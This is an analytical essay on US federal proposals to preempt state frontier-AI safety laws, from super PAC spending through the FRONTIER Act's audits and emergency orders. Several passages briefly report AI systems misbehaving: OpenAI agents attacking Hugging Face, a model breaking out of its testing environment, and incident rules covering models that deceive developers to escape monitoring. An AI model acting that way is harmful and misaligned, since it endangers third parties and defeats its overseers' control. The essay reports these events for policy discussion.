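The companies and their investors have also put money into elections. The main group opposed to state AI laws is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. The group campaigns for a single national framework. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

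Meta set up its own super PACs, and in February 2026 the New York Times reported that the company planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections. A company that fears strict state laws can ask Congress to limit them, or it can try to elect state legislators who will not pass them. If the second approach worked, the company would not need to accept a federal rule in return for the limit.

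On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preemption without a strong federal standard. Amodei later described a mostly defensive effort in 2025 and 2026 that included funding opposition to Leading the Future, fighting the worst attempts at preemption, and helping some state laws pass.

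| Donor or group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework, against separate state laws |
| Meta's super PACs | $65 million planned for 2026 | Friendly candidates, mainly in state races |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | AI safeguards, against weak federal preemption |

Donations are somewhat better evidence of what developers want than endorsements, but these sums are small for the donors. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.03 percent of a year's revenue at its August 2026 rate. The donation supports the company's public statements, because Anthropic paid to defend the states' power to regulate it. It also helped to keep pressure on competitors, so Anthropic may have had a commercial motive too.

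Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's requests. He gave as an individual, and OpenAI's policies need not follow his views. But the group he funded tried to defeat the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, one of the three laws that OpenAI wants Congress to use as the basis of a national standard. Someone could consistently support both the group and OpenAI's requests because they wanted a federal law modelled on the state ones and no further state legislation, or because they expected the campaign to leave no strict law at any level.

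## What each federal preemption proposal would displace

Between May 2025 and November 2026, members of Congress and the White House produced seven main proposals to preempt state AI laws. They differ in which state laws they cover, what federal rule replaces those laws, how long the bar on states lasts, and which state laws they exempt.

### The 2025 moratorium and the December executive order

The earliest attempts came close to null preemption. Jonathan Nash, the law professor who coined the term, described it in *Null Preemption* (2010) as the federal government setting its own regulation at zero and also stopping the states from filling the gap. His main example is greenhouse gases from cars. The Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no power to limit them, and it refused to let states do so. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's argument in 2007, but two years later the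 agency still had no rule.

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 was nearly pure preemption. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and it created no federal safety duties. It exempted laws that treated AI the same as comparable products, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and provisions that carried criminal penalties.

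In the Senate, supporters made the ban a condition of receiving new federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the funds. A late compromise would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on children's online safety, as long as they placed no undue burden on AI systems. The compromise collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the whole provision.

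President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 worked indirectly, because a president cannot override state law by order alone unless Congress has delegated that power. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some broadband money. The order also called for federal legislation, but told the officials drafting it not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

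In the legislative framework described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, as well as control over zoning for AI infrastructure, but could no longer regulate how companies develop AI.

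Nash thinks null preemption is easier to accept when Congress takes both steps than when the executive branch does. By that measure, the moratorium was more legitimate than the executive order, although it would have displaced far more state law. Members of Congress voted on the moratorium and could have been held accountable for the gap it would have left. The order leaves the outcome to state-by-state lawsuits.

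### The Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offered a substantial federal regime in exchange for preemption. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release.

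According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt two other California laws, one of them only in part. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. Under either term, a state could no longer enforce its own law.

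The groups do differ in what would replace the state laws. The three frontier laws would have given way to similar federal duties, plus assessments by federally licensed organizations twice a year. The two other California laws had much weaker replacements:

- **AB 2013** requires developers of any size to post a summary of their training data. The federal reporting duties would have covered only frontier developers, so startups and most open-source developers would have owed nothing.
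- **SB 942** requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. A federal standards agency would have written voluntary standards instead.

On these two subjects the draft was close to null preemption, even though it regulated frontier developers quite heavily. These cases fit well into Nash's category of a mismatch between what the federal government regulates and what it preempts.

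Lawyers disagreed about how much further the clause went. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expected courts to ask what a state law does in practice. By that test, he thought the draft would almost certainly also displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic discrimination law, and some California privacy regulations on automated decisions. He was unsure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, which apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but compliance might require retraining a model.

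DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) read the clause more narrowly and concluded that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would remain unaffected. Trahan's office likewise said the draft would preserve general laws on child sexual abuse material, civil rights and privacy, along with product liability claims. A company can check a user's age, disclose that the user is talking to a machine or filter harmful answers without retraining a model, so laws requiring these steps would probably survive on either reading. Bullock's doubt applies to laws that require changes to the model itself.

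The bar on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office argued that this would force Congress to stay engaged. But if Congress did nothing, the federal transparency and auditing duties would have expired just as states regained their powers.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reported. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but objected to the audits.

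### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. Its preemption clause covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification related to catastrophic risk, and incident reporting. State and local governments could not adopt or enforce laws on these subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers.

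The bill saves four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for the companies and people who deploy or use AI, if they put no duties on developers concerning training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal duties.

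The word "new" is ambiguous, since California could argue that SB 53 predates the federal act and so imposes nothing new. But the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A court would probably take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties, which might let states keep rules that match the federal ones.

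The narrower clause would still preempt state rules in some areas that the federal rules don't cover. Its incident-reporting provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a serious failure of a safety measure, at developers of any size. The federal reporting duty covers only a short list of critical incidents at frontier developers. If a state required chatbot makers to report cases in which their safeguards failed and an adult user was hurt, the clause, read literally, could block that law even though no federal rule required the same report. The clause would also stop states from requiring audits of a frontier lab with large spending and almost no revenue, even though the federal audit rule exempts such a lab.

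In other respects, the clause preempts less than a developer might expect. It does not mention state laws that require developers to be able to shut a model down, or that forbid the release of a dangerous one, as New York's original bill did. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state might therefore be able to ban a model even though it could not demand a test report. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to suspend models. The bill does not settle that argument, because the provision that makes the Secretary's procedure exclusive binds only federal officials.

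The clause has no end date, so between June and July the sponsors replaced a broad, temporary bar on state law with a narrow, permanent one.

### The Senate draft and the November proposals

In September, Reuters reported that Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill. According to Stan's summary of the report, the bill would override state AI laws and apply to the most advanced models, and the senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published a text, so it is unclear whether "state AI laws" means the three frontier statutes or everything the moratorium would have covered.

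By contrast, the two proposals of November 2026 would let stricter state laws stand. Trahan, a Democrat, had co-written both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, so her revised proposal is a large change for her. On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous models in an emergency.

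### Two state laws under each proposal

Suppose a state requires large frontier developers to let an independent laboratory test their frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year, and to send the state the results. It also requires companies to keep chatbots from giving sexual or self-harm content to users under 18, with civil penalties for violations.

| Proposal | Bar on state law | Twice-yearly testing law | Child-safety law |
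|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | 10 years | Blocked, with no federal testing in its place | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Stands unless a court strikes it down; the state risks a lawsuit and some federal money | Stands; the order excludes such laws from the preemption bill it requests |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Blocked for unreleased models; doubtful for released ones | Stands if filters are enough to comply; doubtful if it requires retraining |
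| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Blocked | Stands |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unknown | Probably blocked | Unknown |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | None on stricter laws | Stands if stricter than the federal rule | Stands if stricter than any federal rule |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None on stricter laws | Stands if stricter than the federal rule | Stands if stricter than any federal rule |

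The June draft might leave the testing law in place, because it let states regulate what happens after deployment and many of the law's twice-yearly tests would cover models already on sale. But a court that looked at practical effects might block the law if a developer could fix a failed test only by retraining the model.

Blocking the testing law would also remove more public protection under some bills than under others. The June draft would have had every large frontier developer undergo a federal assessment twice a year anyway, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require this only of the largest developers. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would fall below the Act's top tier, so one yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework would replace two independent tests of its models.

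### One-to-one preemption

Bullock proposed judging these clauses by a standard of one-to-one preemption, under which Congress would remove state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He called this "a very reasonable compromise" and predicted that most AI safety advocates who opposed the June draft would support it or become neutral if its sponsors adopted this standard.

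He opposed a broader clause partly because it would turn groups with no stake in frontier AI into opponents. Child-safety advocates, for example, had no reason to give up state laws for a bill with no child-safety provisions. He also argued that Congress finds it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, so a broad federal ceiling written for the risks of 2026 could remain in place while the technology became far more dangerous. He considered the June draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, but judged that the preemption made the whole bill harmful as written.

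The FRONTIER Act largely answered the political objection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the federal framework addresses, and the consumer group Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill. ARI was less satisfied, judging in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill still needed critical changes.

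The policy objection remains, and the missing end date makes it stronger. A clause can be one-to-one in subject on the day it passes and still leave gaps later, because states can no longer respond to new risks on the preempted subjects and Congress might not. For the exchange to be fair, the federal rules would also have to cover the same firms, set a standard at least as high, and apply from the same date.

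### State law could end before federal rules begin

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no delayed start date, so states would lose the powers it covers as soon as the act became law, before the federal duties began. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

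If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, for example, California could no longer enforce SB 53. The department's rules would be due on 28 December. The Illinois framework and audit duties, due to start on 1 January 2028, would never take effect. Federal law would not require a framework until 1 July 2028, so for a year the frameworks that companies had published under state law would be voluntary promises again. General state laws against fraud would still apply if a company lied about what it did.

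Nash calls this kind of gap regulatory-delay null preemption, and a missed deadline would lengthen it. Some of the risk is limited because the FRONTIER Act itself lists what a framework must contain, so the framework duty would begin after a year even if the department had written no rules. The yearly audit does not depend on a federal licence either. But the largest developers could not hire a licensed verification organization until the department had licensed one. The bill asks Congress's auditors to report every year on how many such organizations exist and whether they can meet demand, which suggests that its drafters foresaw a shortage. When Bullock reviewed the June draft, he also doubted that Commerce would make the work a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

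Nash suggests two remedies. Congress could write background rules that apply if the agency does nothing, or it could delay preemption until the agency issues its regulations. The 1987 appliance law took the second approach, letting states keep their existing standards until a federal standard for the product took effect. For frontier AI, the same approach would add little burden for developers, because they would keep obeying state laws they already obey.

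Delaying preemption until the federal rules are final would also give developers a reason to press the department to finish them, because state laws would stay in force until then. If preemption starts at once, developers have no reason to hurry the rules. A company that mainly wants a single rulebook should accept the delay easily, while one that mainly wants to escape state law should resist it.

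### The case for a broad clause

Supporters of broader preemption have answers to these arguments. The White House framework describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. In an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state, people use them in all fifty, and protection should not depend on where someone lives. The argument has some force for training, because a company trains a model once and a single state's rule about training can therefore govern what everyone else receives.

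A narrow preemption clause may also fail to produce the uniformity that justifies it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a state barred from requiring reports could instead ban releases, impose shutdown requirements or regulate training data, which may burden developers more than reports would. Defenders of a broad clause would rather preempt all state regulation of AI development than leave courts to decide which substitutes states may adopt.

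Supporters of a proposal that displaces state law before federal requirements take effect could argue that the gap is short and that frontier developers would be unlikely to abandon frameworks they will soon need again. Keeping state law in force during the transition could also leave companies building federal compliance systems while still filing in three states.

Nash accepts null preemption where the federal government has found that regulation would do more harm than good and where a state's rule would impose substantial costs on other states. He considers such cases rare. More often, in his view, federal and state governments disagree about how cautious to be, and that disagreement does not justify taking the decision away from the states.

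The interstate argument is strongest for rules on training and weakest for rules on products sold to a state's own residents, such as a children's chatbot. It supports something like the FRONTIER Act plus a limit on state training rules, and gives little support to the House moratorium. It justifies making one national decision about development, but doesn't show that the decision should be to have no rule. The capacity argument, that only the federal government has the expertise to oversee frontier AI, works only if federal officials use that expertise. Bullock accepts this argument and still wants the narrower clause.

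### Where the proposals stand

The executive order remains in force, but none of the congressional proposals has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was referred on 23 July to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, with no later action. The Senate negotiators have not published a bill. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, and said in September that he might hold one. The SAFE AI Act has an outline but no text.

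Supporters of very different preemption proposals agree that Congress should act quickly. On 16 September, after OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ten members of Congress from both parties wrote to House leaders. They called the incidents "warning shots" and asked for urgent legislation on oversight, security and transparency, according to the excerpts in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The signers included Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Jacobs, whose outline would let states go further than Congress.

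The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. That favours the November proposals over the House moratorium. Cruz and Thune will also lose the positions that gave them control of the Senate talks.

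A pure floor, which would let states set stricter rules, would still not be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has pushed to override state laws since 2025, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A federal safety law in the next two years will therefore probably need either some preemption or more Republicans who, like Maloy and Roy, want states to keep their powers. New York's law and most of Illinois's duties will take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

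## Which safety requirements survive the bargaining

A bill with a preemption clause ends certain state rules and sets the duties developers must meet instead. Since 2024, lawmakers have added, cut and restored these duties in successive bills, and that history helps show how much developers' incentives explain which duties survive.

If developers shape the bills, a safety requirement is likely to survive when the leading companies already meet it, when its cost is mostly fixed and therefore small relative to their revenue, and when several states have copied the same text. Open-ended liability is likely to drop out because a company cannot estimate its cost in advance. Powers that let officials block a model are also likely to drop out, because the loss from blocking a model grows with the model's sales.

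### Ten requirements in seven texts

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, contained more of these duties than any state law enacted since. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

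The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept the ban on releasing dangerous models but left out the shutdown and audit requirements. Governor Hochul's amendments then removed the ban. The table shows which of ten requirements appear in these texts and the later ones.

| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
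|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly |
| Licensed verifiers | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | For the largest developers |
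| Minimum standards set by rule | For audits | No | No | Possible | No | Possible | Required |
| Official power to stop a model | Through a court | No | Through a court | No | No | No | Emergency orders |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Duty not to release unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New right for injured people to sue developers | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

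Representative Trahan's revised proposal of November 2026 would leave stricter state laws in force. States could therefore add to federal requirements, including on audits and incident reports, where the FRONTIER Act would prevent them from doing so.

### How well the prediction does

Developers' incentives give a clear prediction for eight of the ten requirements. The prediction for audits is unclear because their cost is mostly fixed but few companies had them before. The prediction for shutdown is unclear because the requirement costs a closed developer almost nothing, while an open-weight developer cannot shut down copies that others hold.

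| Requirement | Prediction | Three enacted state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Survives | All three | In |
| Incident reports | Survives | All three | In |
| Whistleblower protection | Survives | Two of three | Out |
| Outside audit | Unclear | Illinois only | In |
| Licensed verifiers | Drops out | None | In |
| Minimum standards set by rule | Drops out | Possible in New York | In |
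| Official power to stop a model | Drops out | None | In |
| Shutdown capability | Unclear | None | Out |
| Duty not to release unsafe models | Drops out | None | Out |
| New right to sue developers | Drops out | None | Out |

For the enacted laws, the prediction is right or mostly right on seven of the eight. The exception is New York, where the amendments that removed the release ban also created an office that can issue regulations. For the FRONTIER Act, the prediction is right on four of eight, no better than chance.

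Neither score deserves much weight. The three state laws share most of their text, so they amount to little more than one observation, and it is easy to fit a prediction to laws that already exist. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A provision in an introduced bill has survived its sponsors' negotiations, but not yet the lobbying that comes before a vote. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with a shutdown duty and a release ban, but the governor vetoed it.

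### Frameworks and incident reports

Safety frameworks fit the prediction on all three counts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish them. California then required large developers to do so, New York and Illinois copied the text, and the June 2026 draft followed it closely. By then, developers who wanted to remove the requirement would have had to argue against frameworks they had already published on their own websites.

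Incident reporting was not yet routine when California required it, but it costs developers little. The drafting history shows the influence of the state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. Unlike the state laws, it did not count cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act included those cases and adopted the 72-hour deadline used by New York and Illinois.

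The federal FRONTIER Act goes further than state law on reporting loss of control of a model. California counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model. If a model escaped its test environment and hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report it to California but would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The public would gain a warning it does not get now, with almost no burden on the company.

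### Audits and licensed verifiers

SB 1047 and early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have required yearly audits. California's drafters dropped them in response to opponents, New York's legislature passed its bill without them, and Illinois then enacted them in 2026. By then OpenAI had come to support audits, and both it and Anthropic backed the Illinois law. A requirement can evidently fail one year and pass the next, once the leading companies accept it.

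Licensed verifiers are harder to explain. None of the three state laws has a licensing system, so Congress had no common text to copy. Virginia's legislature considered one in 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the enacted version only directs a commission to study the idea. We would expect that outcome from the incentives, although Virginia's legislators may instead have doubted that a state could license experts in frontier AI.

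The June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Under the sponsors' July revision, large developers would need only a yearly audit, similar to the one in Illinois, of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Roughly five very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out what happens when a verifier finishes an assessment:

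1. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days the developer describes what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within 7 more days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

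The bill penalizes developers for skipping certain steps, but making the recommended corrections is not one of them. A developer could receive an opinion that its precautions were inadequate, pass it on to the department and keep selling the model. The department must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not say how strict they have to be. The verifier must refer a case to the Commerce Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must then do so within 72 hours.

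The verifiers are therefore less of an exception than they first appear. Their reports could embarrass a company and give officials evidence against it, but the verifiers could not block anything, so for a developer they are mostly a predictable expense. They would still be a stronger check than any of the three state laws provides, because someone outside the company would judge whether its precautions were sufficient. The state laws at most have an auditor check whether the company kept its own promises.

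### Emergency orders

The prediction fails most clearly on the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison lists no such power in the June draft. In the July bill, it takes up about 16 of the 74 pages.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too immediate for that, the Secretary could issue the order first and explain why in writing. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

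Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary replaced it with a final order that day, the model could stay off the market until 14 July, or longer with renewals.

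Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never rule on it, although the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A federal district court in Washington could review a final order, but could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during review unless the court suspended it.

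A power like this could cost a leading company a lot of money. At its August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic brings in about $8 billion in 45 days. If an order cost it a tenth of that, the $800 million loss would equal 40 years of the illustrative $20 million annual compliance bill. The civil penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation per day, less than 6 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a fine for a single violation would be a weak deterrent. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilfully disobeying an order is a stronger one.

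The section also limits how federal officials can restrict models, which developers want. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section. The bill explicitly binds the President too, and lets a developer sue over a restriction that officials impose in any other way. On 12 June, between the draft and the bill, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. An order under the section would be better for a developer than such use of export controls, because it would come with written reasons, a time limit and a hearing.

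The incentive theory can therefore be revised. Developers may resist giving officials discretion when the officials would otherwise have none, but accept a limited power when it would otherwise be unlimited. The timing fits, since the provision appeared only after the June order. But this revision was made after the fact, and the provision would also appeal to any legislator who disliked how the department had acted. It also protects developers only partly, because an official who restricted a model mainly over espionage or trade policy could still rely on other laws.

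### The duties that dropped out

The shutdown requirement was the first to be dropped. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to stop training a model and to shut down every copy under its control. An early draft of SB 53 asked companies only to describe their shutdown procedures, and the final law does not mention them. Compliance costs for closed developers cannot explain the change, because they can already switch their models off. The duty threatened open-weight developers most, and Meta and the investors who back open models opposed SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act would punish a developer for disobeying an emergency order but would not require it to prepare for one, for example by practising how to withdraw a model that its own staff and systems depend on.

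The ban on releasing unsafe models had more support, since two legislatures passed versions of it, but neither became law. The FRONTIER Act replaces the ban with a power for the Secretary to intervene. Under the original RAISE Act, a developer would have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if no official had noticed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release would be lawful until the Secretary acted. A developer would know whether its release was lawful, but the government would have to spot the danger first, with far less information than the company has.

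A weaker form of the ban survives. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model, and the developer must comply with that framework. A company that wrote "we will not release a model above this risk threshold" would have to follow that rule, but it could also write a looser threshold.

Open-ended liability has shrunk as well. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek penalties for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act also sets $1 million per violation but counts each day separately, so a violation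 would have to continue for 50 days to match SB 1047's maximum first penalty for that model.

None of the seven texts gives injured people a new right to sue a developer. The FRONTIER Act leaves general state law alone, so an ordinary negligence claim would remain possible. Democrats who want stronger liability rules have pursued them separately. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Keeping liability in its own bill makes the safety bill easier to pass, but it also makes it easier for Congress to enact safety requirements without new liability rules.

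The FRONTIER Act omits whistleblower protection, even though it places little burden on companies and two of the three states have it. The omission is probably a by-product of how the bill was drafted. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), put frontier governance in its first title and whistleblower protection in a separate section. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the sponsors turned the frontier core of that 269-page draft into its own bill within seven weeks. California's and Illinois's protections would probably remain in force, because the preemption clause covers what developers disclose, not what their employees do. But an engineer in a state without such a law would have no specific protection, and engineers are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework.

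### Alarm, bargaining or agreement

Public alarm is the most obvious alternative to the incentive theory. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its cyber capabilities. Bullock finds the change clearest among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the national security risks for months. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Democratic cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

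Alarm explains why members of both parties would accept a power to stop a model, but it explains the bill's details poorly. The June draft came two months after the Mythos announcement and apparently had no such power. The July incident cannot have prompted the emergency section either, because the bill's text is dated 22 July and 16 pages of hearing and appeal procedure take more than a few days to draft. The bill also lacks containment and shutdown duties, which alarm should have revived first. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a month later that Subramanyam was still trying to add containment rules, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

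If the parties are trading federal duties for preemption of state rules, a narrower preemption clause should come with weaker duties. The sponsors narrowed the clause a great deal between June and July, and some duties did weaken. Licensed verifiers now cover fewer companies, and whistleblower protection was dropped. But the reporting deadline became shorter, minimum standards became compulsory, and emergency orders were added. Developers may have valued the narrower, permanent clause more than the broad three-year one, which would be consistent with such a trade, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell.

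The sponsors needed votes as well as industry's consent. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the June draft. Stronger duties and narrower preemption were both ways to win Democrats back, and they also won over outside groups. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, had concerns about the draft but praised both the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions in a release on Capitol Releases. A coalition like this gives each member the provision it cares about most, which may be why the July bill is stricter than either a developer or a cautious Republican would have written alone.

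The last explanation is that the surviving duties may be sensible, and that people with no stake in them agree. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Framework requirements would be expected to survive whether the reason was this agreement or their low cost, so their survival doesn't show which explanation is right.

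The experts whom California Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation. SB 53 made the first three compulsory but dropped compulsory audits, which were the most expensive requirement and the one opponents attacked. Legislators seem to have started with the measures the experts agreed on, then let companies' objections determine which became law.

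### How a duty can survive and still weaken

A requirement can keep its name from one bill to the next but lose most of its effect. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit has the same weakness that Bullock found in Illinois's audit, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a more agreeable one the next year.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and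 the factories they audited cut pollution. Anthropic's June 2026 framework included random assignment among its options, but neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires it.

The FRONTIER Act adds some safeguards against lax licensed verifiers. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had flagged the problem. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could therefore lose its licence but would not owe damages. A developer sued for negligence could also cite the verifier's approval as evidence of care.

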